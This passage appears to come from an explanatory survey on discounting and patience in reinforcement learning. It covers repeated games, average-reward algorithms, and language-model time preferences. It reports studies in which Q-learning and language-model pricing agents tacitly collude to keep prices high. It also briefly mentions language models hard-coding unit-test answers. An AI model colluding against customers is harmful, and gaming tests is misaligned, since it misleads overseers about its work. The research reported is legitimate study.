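| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| The players take turns defecting | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.5 |
| One always cooperates, the other defects on every second step | 1.5 and 4 | 0.84 |

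Raising γ adds stable outcomes without removing any. Mutual defection stays stable at every γ because, as Modica (2025) notes, playing an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game. The most patient players can cooperate fully, but they can also settle into an arrangement in which one exploits the other. In the PEACE and ATTACK game, patience even stabilizes an outcome that is worse for both players than the one short-sighted players would reach. Predicting whether patient players will cooperate therefore also requires knowing how they learn, what they expect of each other and where they start.

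These results assume that players see each other's actions perfectly. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked which equilibria hold at every γ above some threshold, just as a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal at every γ above some threshold. With perfect observation, a slightly weaker folk theorem still holds. But if each player in the prisoner's dilemma privately sees only a noisy signal of what the other did, and the two signals are independent given the actions, the only such equilibrium is permanent defection. Cooperation in that setting relies on players being exactly indifferent between two actions at some point, and rewards that make them indifferent at one γ generally don't at another, so cooperation depends on knowing γ precisely, however patient the players are.

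### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Cooperation among players can harm everyone else. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never communicate.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether learning algorithms would find such an arrangement by themselves. Two Q-learning agents sold similar products and chose among 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the previous period. Each maximised its own profit with γ = 0.95. The agents chose at random at first and experimented less over time. Training ended when neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

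Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. The agents reached 70% to 90%, depending on the settings for learning and experimentation. In the main set-up, the figure was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since agents that have learned badly may overlook a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent forced to cut its price ended up worse off. The agents never learned to retaliate permanently, probably because a single random experiment would then have trapped both in a price war.

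The effect of γ was mostly what the theory predicts. In this market, permanent retaliation could sustain the monopoly price only when γ was above about 0.4. As Calvano and colleagues lowered γ, profit fell smoothly from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35, and rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price could account for about 12% by itself. But profit rose slightly when γ went below 0.35, and fell when γ was very close to one. Calvano and colleagues attribute both effects to learning, because γ changes how fast a Q-learning agent updates its estimates, and Q-learning works poorly when γ is near one. The experiment is good evidence that patience affects how these agents behave, but it can't fully separate the effect of patience from that of learning quality.

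### Objections about training time and realism

At a typical setting, the agents took about 850,000 periods to settle. That is several years if a period lasts a few minutes, although profits began to rise much earlier. A firm could train its agent in simulation first, but agents learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

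Other economists doubted that the collusion was genuine. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work that attributes similar results to too little exploration or the design of the learning rule. John Asker and colleagues, for example, found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disputed algorithms explored mechanically, and that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

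More recent tests suggest Q-learning is not typical. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB were near competitive prices. One of the seven, PPO, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises cumulative reward. It moved to competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, so planning for later profit was not enough to produce collusion.

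Patience was not necessary for high prices. UCB estimates the profit from each price and favours prices it has not tried much. It does not account for how a rival will respond later, yet two UCB sellers kept prices at 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. High prices are therefore weak evidence that an agent is patient.

### Language models as sellers

Language models largely avoid the problem of training time. Sara Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. According to Lee, prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that such agents work in many environments from plain instructions, so they could plausibly be used in practice.

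Lee ran markets with four sellers for 200 periods, using a cheap model from each of four providers. All received the same instruction to maximise cumulative profit over the long run, in a game of unknown length. On the same profit scale, all-Claude markets reached 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. The folk theorem allows such a range of outcomes for one objective, though the GPT markets never settled into a stable pattern.

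In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This threat of retaliation was much weaker than the one Calvano and colleagues' agents learned, and Gemini's rivals profited from that weakness.

The way a seller uses a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set a price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices. Agents moved to competitive prices when they received summaries and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods. Further tests in a market with differentiated products suggested that this difference came mostly from the information, since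 hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects of any single change, while changing the form of the answer had little effect. This fits the theory, because an agent can't easily punish a price cut it can't see.

In their plans, the agents with full histories often wrote that a profitable undercut might lead the rival to lower its prices later, and sometimes rejected the undercut for that reason. The folk theorem is based on the same reasoning, although Bichler and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

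Real markets are also more complicated than these simulations. Calvano and colleagues point out that a rival may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and an algorithm that can't distinguish this from cheating may misjudge when to retaliate. However, Lee cites some evidence from the field, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

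## Learning algorithms for discounted and average reward

Profits in the pricing experiments fell when γ was very close to one, and Calvano and colleagues attributed this to the learning algorithm. The problem is general, because discounting makes learning tractable but helps less as γ approaches one. Removing the discount altogether requires different algorithms, whose convergence is harder to prove.

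### Q-learning

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can solve the Bellman equation directly. A learning agent has to work from the rewards and states it observes. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When it takes a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

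The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened.

Take the two-state machine, with every estimate at 0 and α = 0.1. The first day's earnings of 6 raise the estimate for a sound machine to 0.6, which is still a long way from the correct value:

| γ | Correct value of a sound machine | Advantage of repairing a worn machine over running it |
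|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32.1 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 302.0 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 3,002.0 | 1.00 |

The owner's only decision depends on the last column. At γ = 0.999, the agent has to learn values near 3,000 accurately enough to detect a difference of 1.

The contraction makes this possible because old errors shrink by a factor of γ in each round. But observed transitions are random, so each round also adds new errors. If each round adds an error of at most e, the total error settles at no more than e/(1−γ). This bound is 10e at γ = 0.9 and 1,000e at γ = 0.999, and there is no bound at γ = 1.

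A low γ avoids this difficulty but can change which policy is optimal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at the far end. Staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Walking to the goal costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps and nothing afterwards. An agent with γ below about 0.92 stays at the start, even though the undiscounted cost of walking is 15 and that of staying is infinite.

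### What happens without the discount

Suppose we apply the Bellman update to the two-state machine with γ = 1, starting from zero:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Worn | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Difference | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The values grow without limit, but from the third round they rise by 3 each time, which is the gain, and the difference between the states stays at 6, which is the difference in bias. Relative value iteration, a classical planning method, subtracts the value of a reference state after every round to keep the values bounded.

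The update is no longer a contraction. If one guess exceeds another by 5 in every state, the gap is still 5 after the update. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, note that no choice of norm changes this. Errors in the differences between states also may not shrink. In the process from the NOW and LATER example, which alternates between A (reward 0) and B (reward 2), the computed value of B minus that of A goes 0, 2, 0, 2 and never settles at the correct 1.

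### Learning the gain along with the values

The first average-reward learning algorithms replaced the discount with an estimate of the gain. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, credit Anton Schwartz with the earliest, in 1993. His R-learning subtracts an estimate R̄ of the gain from each reward, so the temporal-difference error becomes

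δ = r − R̄ + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

It adjusts R̄ only after actions that look best under the current estimates, so that experiments with other actions do not distort it.

Relative value iteration (RVI) Q-learning, which Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar published in 2001, computes the gain estimate from the Q values themselves:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r − f(Q) + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

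The simplest f(Q) is the estimate for one fixed state and action, called the reference. If all the estimates drift upwards together, f(Q) rises too, and subtracting it pushes them back down. Yu and colleagues call this self-regulation, and they prove convergence for any sufficiently smooth f that strictly increases, without limit, as we add a larger and larger constant to every estimate. In the machine example, if the reference is running a sound machine, its estimate converges to the gain, which is 3. The estimates for repairing a worn machine and running a worn machine converge to −3 and −4.

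Differential Q-learning, from *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020), uses one error to correct both quantities. At each step the agent:

1. takes an action and observes the reward and the next state;
2. computes δ as in R-learning;
3. adds αδ to Q(s,a);
4. adds ηαδ to R̄, where η is a second positive step-size parameter.

Suppose the differences between the Q values are already right but R̄ is 2 instead of 3. The error δ then averages +1 for every action, so R̄ rises. Because the agent estimates the gain using δ, not by averaging the rewards it collects, it can try actions in any proportions as long as it keeps trying all of them.

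Differential Q-learning is a form of RVI Q-learning. Every change in R̄ is η times a change in some Q value, so R̄ always equals a constant plus η times the sum of all the Q values, and that sum is self-regulating, as RVI Q-learning requires. If the machine's estimates all start at 0 and η is 1, its final Q values must add to 3, as 5⅓, −⅔ and −1⅔ do.

### What replaces the contraction

Self-regulation stops the common drift, but proving that the differences converge requires further argument. Yu and colleagues prove that RVI Q-learning converges with probability one in weakly communicating problems. Their proof restricts how fast the step sizes shrink and requires the agent to keep updating every state and action in a balanced way. Both conditions are stricter than those for discounted Q-learning. The original convergence proof relied on an unproven assertion about stability, and two later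 proofs argued for that assertion incorrectly. In some weakly communicating problems, the optimality equation has solutions that differ by more than a constant. The algorithm may then converge only to a set of solutions, rather than a single one, unless the step sizes satisfy further conditions.

Chen and colleagues recovered a contraction by using a "lazy" version of the process, which stays where it is with probability one half at every step and otherwise moves as usual. This leaves the optimal policies and the gain unchanged. In the alternating process above, the computed difference between B and A becomes 2 after one round and stays there. That is the correct value for the lazy process, and halving it gives 1, the correct value for the original process.

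They also use a new measure of error that ignores constants and accounts for several steps ahead. Every lazy update shrinks the error by this measure if some state is reachable from everywhere under every stationary policy. The machine meets this condition through its worn state, but the two workshops joined by a door do not, since a worker can stay in either one for ever.

The guaranteed shrinkage may be tiny. If K is the longest expected time to reach the special state, the factor in the proof is (1 − 1/(K × 2^K))^(1/(K+1)). At K = 10 this is about 0.99999, comparable to a discount factor with an effective horizon of over 110,000 steps. The theorem establishes a good rate of improvement as data accumulate but doesn't guarantee fast learning in practice.

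### Removing the constant from discounted values

Discounted and average-reward learning can behave similarly, even though their proofs differ. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of a fixed policy from errors like those above, often as a weighted sum of a few features of the state. In *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002) showed that as γ approaches one, the value function from discounted TD approaches the one from average-reward TD. Discounted TD usually includes a constant feature, which has the same value in every state. If this feature is scaled suitably, the two algorithms also behave similarly during learning. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy suggest that average-reward TD learned faster in some earlier experiments because the constant feature was poorly scaled.

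The expansion of discounted value makes this plausible. If the gain is the same in every state, so is the term g/(1−γ), and the constant feature has to represent it. If that feature equals 1, its weight may have to grow into the thousands. Making the feature ten times larger multiplies each update's effect on the constant part of the estimate by a hundred.

In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead remove the term by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward and running an ordinary discounted algorithm on the result. In one of their examples, a process cycles through three states and receives a reward of 3 on leaving the first. At γ = 0.99, the states' ordinary values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and their centred values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Their version of Q-learning has the same two updates as differential Q-learning, except that γ multiplies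 the value of the next state.

They tested it on a queueing problem in which the agent uses the number of free servers to decide whether to accept or reject jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. The table gives the typical size of the values the agent learned.

| γ | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

The uncentred value at γ = 0.999 should probably be near 2,700, ten times the value at 0.99, so ordinary Q-learning seems to have reached only about half the correct value when training stopped. Its average reward also got worse at high γ. Centred Q-learning performed as well as or better than the ordinary version at every γ, and its performance did not degrade as γ approached one. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards greatly changed how the ordinary algorithm learned but had almost no effect on the centred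 one.

The average-reward estimate has to be for the policy being evaluated, because an error of k in it adds an error of k/(1−γ) to every value. In a seven-state test, the policy being evaluated had an average reward of 0.25, but the agent was following a different policy. A plain running average of the rewards settled near 0.5, which gives an error of 25 in each value at γ = 0.99. Updating the estimate from the temporal-difference error, as differential Q-learning does, largely avoided this error.

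Centring also assumes that the task never ends. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches an exit, subtracting the average makes every reward 0, and the agent has no reason to hurry. Shifting rewards had a similar effect on agents that could shut down.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports a larger test of centring, using five common deep learning algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. Centring helped in many tasks and did no harm in the rest. Unlike in the smaller experiments, performance still fell as γ approached one, but much less sharply than without centring, so γ still needed tuning.

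The same study shows how much ordinary training depends on resets, which return the agent to a starting state. Wan and colleagues designed their reset-free tasks so that a robot could recover from any mistake, because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if the agent may get stuck permanently. The robots still got stuck in poor positions that they could have left, and occasional random resets improved the final policies considerably. When the robots had to reset after a fall, with a penalty of 10, agents that also counted the rewards after the reset learned to accept more falls in order to move faster.

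Average-reward TD still has some weaknesses. Its first convergence proof assumed that no combination of features is constant across states, which rules out even a simple table with one entry per state, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026). The paper removes this assumption with an algorithm that samples two independent runs of the process and matches discounted TD in how learning time depends on the difficulty of the problem. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (Kim, Cho and Laber, 2025) found the standard algorithm very sensitive to its step size, and stabilised it by shrinking the step automatically when the features are large.

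### How much data learning takes

Theorists usually compare discounted and average reward by the number of samples an agent needs. The standard setting has S states, A actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the agent chooses. The agent must find a policy within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled the number of samples up to constant factors:

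| Criterion | Method | Samples needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | Estimate the transition probabilities, then solve the estimated problem | SA log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Average reward | The same, with a tuned γ | SAH log(SA/δ) / ε² |
| Average reward | The same, without a discount | SAD log(SA/δ) / ε² |

H is an upper bound on the span of the optimal bias, the largest difference in bias between two states (plus one, if the span is very small). D is the diameter, the expected time to travel as fast as possible between the two states that are furthest apart. The span never exceeds the diameter and may be far smaller. Suppose a building has a storeroom that takes a million steps to reach, so D is a million. H can still be small if an agent that starts in the storeroom can leave quickly and loses little reward by starting there.

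The cube in the first row is partly due to how the error is measured. There ε is an error in total discounted value, which itself grows with the horizon. If we instead want an error of x per step, then ε = x/(1−γ), and the number of samples is proportional to SA/((1−γ)x²), which grows only linearly with the effective horizon.

This also explains how a discounted method can solve an average-reward problem. Using a γ below one can lower the gain by up to about H(1−γ), so the effective horizon should be roughly H/x to keep that loss near x. Putting this horizon into the previous formula gives SAH/x³, a rate that earlier work had reached. Zurek and Chen's sharper analysis replaces the remaining factor of 1/(1−γ) with H, the span of the problem, so the number of samples needed falls to SAH/x² and no longer depends on the planning horizon.

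The best γ depends on the amount of data. With n samples for each state and action, Zurek and Chen set the effective horizon to √(nH/log(8SA/δ)), so quadrupling the data doubles the horizon. The constants in their theorem are large, and they did not try to optimise them. With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 per step only after about 7.7 billion samples of each action in each state, at an effective horizon of about 80,000. The result is better read as showing how the data requirement grows than as an estimate of its size.

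The span-based result requires a weakly communicating problem and a known H. The undiscounted method needs neither H nor D, but its theorem assumes a communicating problem, or a weakly communicating one in an extended version. The matching lower bounds apply to learners that decide in advance how often to sample each action, and an adaptive learner might do slightly better. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, list an earlier method that reaches the span-based rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the span. They also show how much more data is needed to guard against an inaccurate simulator. If each transition distribution may be off by σ, and the target error is small compared with σ times the span, the factor H in the data requirement grows by about σH². With a span of 1,000 and σ = 0.01, the learner needs around ten times as much data.

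Q-learning stores no model of the transitions, and for a long time its average-reward guarantees were much weaker. *Feasible Q-Learning for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) runs discounted Q-learning while gradually raising γ towards one. The method needs no advance knowledge of the problem, but the number of samples needed to find a policy with error ε grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error could take 256 times as much data. Chen and colleagues' lazy Q-learning reduces this to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Their result also covers an agent that learns from a single continuous run instead of a simulator.

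None of these guarantees covers an unknown problem in which the agent can make an irreversible mistake. An agent with a simulator can sample the consequences safely, but one that learns by acting may find out that a choice was permanent only after making it.

### Is discounted reward a proper objective?

Naik and colleagues (2019) raise a stronger objection than slow learning. They argue that discounting does not define an optimisation problem in a continuing task, meaning one that never ends, if the agent uses function approximation. Such an agent computes its actions from a limited set of parameters, for example in a neural network, because the problem has too many states for a table. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the paper, makes a related case with Andrew Barto in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018).

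A discounted-optimal policy has to be at least as good as every other from every state. With a table such a policy always exists, but an agent that can represent only some policies may have no such policy available. Suppose a process alternates between states X and Y whatever the agent does, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Action a pays 10 in X and 0 in Y, and action b pays 0 in X and 9 in Y. At γ = 0.8:

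| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 27.8 | 22.2 | 5 |
| Always b | 20 | 25 | 4.5 |

An agent that could see the state would choose a in X and b in Y. This one cannot, and neither policy is better from both states. Randomising between the actions does not help, because making a more likely raises the value from X and lowers it from Y.

To rank the policies we need a single number, such as a weighted average of the two values. The ranking then depends on the weights, and b wins if Y has more than about 74% of the weight. Naik and colleagues consider weighting by where the agent starts, but reject it because a long-lived agent may never return to its starting state. They prefer to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Here each state gets half the weight, so a scores 25 and b scores 22.5. These scores are the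 average rewards divided by 1−γ, which follows from the identity in the limit theory. The discount therefore doesn't affect the ranking, and Naik and colleagues conclude that we may as well maximise average reward directly.

Even so, Q-learning can fail to maximise average reward, depending on γ, because it picks the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, without weighting states. In a version of one of their examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between two five-step loops. One gives a reward of 1 on its first step, and the other gives a reward of 2 on its last. The second has twice the average reward, but Q-learning chooses the first whenever γ is below about 0.84.

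The paper's title seems too strong. Discounted value from a fixed starting distribution is a single number for each policy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents standard methods for maximising it. The real objection is that this is the wrong number to maximise for an agent whose start is unimportant. But if the discount represents interest or a risk that the process ends, early rewards matter more, and the starting distribution is a sensible way to weight states.

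Another reply is to raise γ. In the example, a is better from both states once γ exceeds 0.9. Naik and colleagues object that the γ needed depends on the environment, which is unknown, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches one. The first objection still holds, but reward centring, which two of them later helped to develop, has weakened the second.

Average reward gives each policy a single number only when the gain does not depend on the starting state. Naik and colleagues assume this independence. In a multichain problem, one policy can have a higher gain than another from one state and a lower gain from a different state, so the policies again lack a complete ranking. Even when the ranking is complete, it ranks WASTE and STAY equally.

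### The missing discount in policy-gradient code

Much working code optimises neither discounted nor average reward exactly. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases an objective. For discounted value from the start, the correct direction is a sum over the states visited, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^t. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) observes that most modern methods leave this weight out, although they still discount the rewards that follow each action. The omission is meant to improve stability and reduce noise. At γ = 0.99, a visit at step 1,000 would have a weight of about 0.00004, and the agent would learn almost nothing from it.

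The omission can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the agent in the example above starts in Y, with γ = 0.8. The correct discounted gradient gives more weight to Y than to X and moves the policy towards b. Without the weights, X and Y count equally and the policy moves towards a, which has the higher average reward. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016) notes that in certain cases the usual update maximises average reward, even though it uses discounted action values.

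This works in the example because the agent's actions never affect which state comes next. In general they do, and *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) points out that the shortened update does not properly account for how a change in policy alters the states the agent visits. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) constructs a case where the usual update drives the agent towards always choosing the worse of two actions. The better action gives an immediate reward of 1, and choosing it every time eventually leads to a further reward of 100. The other has no advantage under either objective. The agent has a single parameter, so it must behave the same way in every state. The paper argues that the setup is not contrived, because states share parameters whenever an agent uses function approximation.

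## The horizons of trained agents and proposals to shorten them

The theory so far treats γ as a property of the agent. In a trained system, γ is a setting in the training code, and the finished system may never compute a discounted sum. The results about patience apply to such a system only if training at a given γ produces an agent that weighs the future roughly according to that γ.

### Training discount, episode length and acquired patience

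Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot with γ = 0.99 in episodes of 500 steps, then runs it in an office for a year. The training discount determines how much credit an action gets for a later reward. Because each episode ends at step 500, the robot never experiences rewards that would arrive after that. Its acquired time preference is how it weighs a clean floor today against a worn motor next month. It never faced that choice in training, so neither setting determines how it will choose.

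Even the choices an agent faced in training may be weak evidence of its patience. Suppose that in training it can always take 1 now or 3 ten steps later. Waiting is optimal if 3γ¹⁰ > 1, which means γ above about 0.896, so training reinforces waiting whether γ is 0.9, 0.99 or 1. If the agent later has to choose between 1 now and 3 after a thousand steps, it will take the 1 if it discounts with γ = 0.99, because it then values the delayed reward at about 0.0001, but it will wait if it has learned to take the larger reward. Krakovna and Kramar's observation that many goals are compatible with the same training therefore applies to patience too.

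### Does reward become the goal?

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will mostly not pursue reward for its own sake. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which include most reinforcement learning of language models. In these methods, reward changes the network so that the actions that led to it become more likely in similar situations. If an operator presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no reason to press the button itself, because training never strengthened a desire for button presses.

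On this view, γ controls how strongly a late reward reinforces an early action. With γ = 0, only the reward that immediately follows an action reinforces it. The discount affects which habits the agent forms, but does not necessarily make it prefer early rewards.

Turner considers two replies. The first is that some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that such theorems require the agent to try everything, and that a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. But evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that, and training that selects for reward selects equally for whatever reliably accompanies it. For example, if the goal in every training episode is the only red object, training selects for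 reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

Others think that reward and goal often coincide. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that plan when they act, predicting the rewards of possible futures and choosing the best. If such a planner multiplies predicted rewards by powers of γ, γ directly sets how patient it is.

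For other agents, stronger optimisation can bring the agent's horizon closer to the training horizon, but only where training covers the relevant choices. Suppose the training above also offers a choice between 1 now and 3 after 100 steps, and another between 1 now and 3 after 150 steps. To do well at γ = 0.99, an agent must wait for the 3 in the first choice and take the 1 in the second. Only discount factors between about 0.989 and 0.993 fit both choices, so an agent that simply prefers larger rewards would lose reward on the second, and training would push it to change.

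Turner's argument seems right about the mechanism, and it means that we can't read an agent's patience directly off its training code, though the two may still be related. A direct test would be to train the same model with several discount factors and then offer it delays that it had not met in training. Cheating by language models doesn't settle the question either, because a model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests may be pursuing reward, or may have learned to make tests pass.

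### Discounting in language-model training

A common way to train a language model by reinforcement learning treats one response as a complete episode. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. The model writes 16 responses to a task, and a program scores each one. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a response, roughly a word or part of a word, gets the same credit. The episode is finite and has no discount within it. Responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so a discount of even 0.999 per token would have cut the first token's credit in a full-length response to less than a ten-millionth of its undiscounted value.

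Training can use discounting when a task takes several turns. Baronio and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In each training episode, the model had four turns to write a kernel, see the test results and improve it. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. The reward for each turn was that turn's score plus the discounted scores of later turns, with a discount factor of γ = 0.4.

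Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third runs at one and a half times that speed. The scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. These are the first turn's rewards if the episode stops there:

| γ | Reward for the first turn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 2.60 |

Baronio and colleagues rejected a discount factor of γ = 0 because it gives the model nothing for a failed attempt that leads to a good kernel. They also rejected giving every turn the best score in the episode, which ignores what each turn contributed. They tested discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8. Over eight turns, 0.4 gave the best results when they added up the discounted scores, but 0.8 worked better with fewer turns when they used the highest discounted score instead.

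The effective horizon at γ = 0.4 is less than two turns, but the trained model kept improving its kernels over eight turns, twice the length of its training episodes. It also improved them faster than a version trained on single turns did. With 16 attempts per task, both versions solved 82% of the test tasks, compared with 56% for the original model. The multi-turn version's fastest kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 times for the single-turn version.

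Similar projects chose quite different values of γ. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses γ = 0.6 over three turns, which puts about 51% of the total weight on the first. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) also allows three turns but sets γ = 1, and reports that γ = 0 made even the first attempt substantially worse, because the model no longer got credit for writing code that it could improve later. Baronio and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLEF, that gives a single pass-or-fail reward for the final attempt. These are specialised coding systems, so they are weak evidence about how the largest laboratories train general models. In these systems, though, designers chose γ to assign credit between turns, apparently without a view about how patient the finished model should be.

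### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Researchers have tried to measure language models' time preferences with questions from experimental economics, such as whether to take $20 today or $55 in two months. The early results conflict. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Goli and Singh found in 2024 that models were less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to models' choices and judged their discounting to be much more irrational than rational. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, that a geometric curve fitted them poorly, and that the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, but its main analysis left out models whose choices gave no consistent curve. A model that acted on hyperbolic preferences would also be prone to reversing its plans, like someone who joins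 a gym intending to exercise and never does.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave small Qwen models a standard 27-item questionnaire. It estimates a discount rate k, where a reward d days away is worth 1/(1+kd) of its immediate value. The models' rates were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 180 days is worth about $30 today to a person and more than $52 to the models. Asking the models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

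The same researchers tested whether the smaller model's choices made sense. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years for using the money. Only the $20,000 would arrive before the deadline, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended largely on the order of the options. Of 29 other models, only frontier ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A low measured discount rate therefore doesn't mean much for a model that ignores whether a payment can arrive in time.

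Other experiments infer patience from a sequence of actions. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the position of an unemployed worker who receives one job offer a day and keeps an accepted job for ever. The lowest wage the worker accepts reveals γ. Suppose the benefit is 50 a day and offers are equally likely to be 100 or 110. Rejecting an offer of 100 costs 50 today and gives an even chance of an extra 10 a day from tomorrow. This is worthwhile only if 5γ/(1−γ) > 50, or γ above about 0.91. A coherent worker also rejects every wage below the benefit and accepts every wage above a single threshold. Cook and colleagues found that models' choices were less consistent in this task than in simple sharing games, and that their preferences were more fragile.

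*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. The agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, could take a reward of 1 at any minute or wait about 20 minutes for a reward of 2. In 19,200 runs, 75.9% waited to the end, 12.5% took the smaller reward at once and about 12% took it later.

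A geometric discounter waits for the larger reward if γ is above about 0.966 per minute and otherwise eats the smaller one immediately. Neither a geometric nor a hyperbolic discounter starts waiting and then gives in, because the larger reward gets closer every minute while the smaller one stays the same. So no single discount curve of either kind explains the agents that gave in later, unless their choices were partly random.

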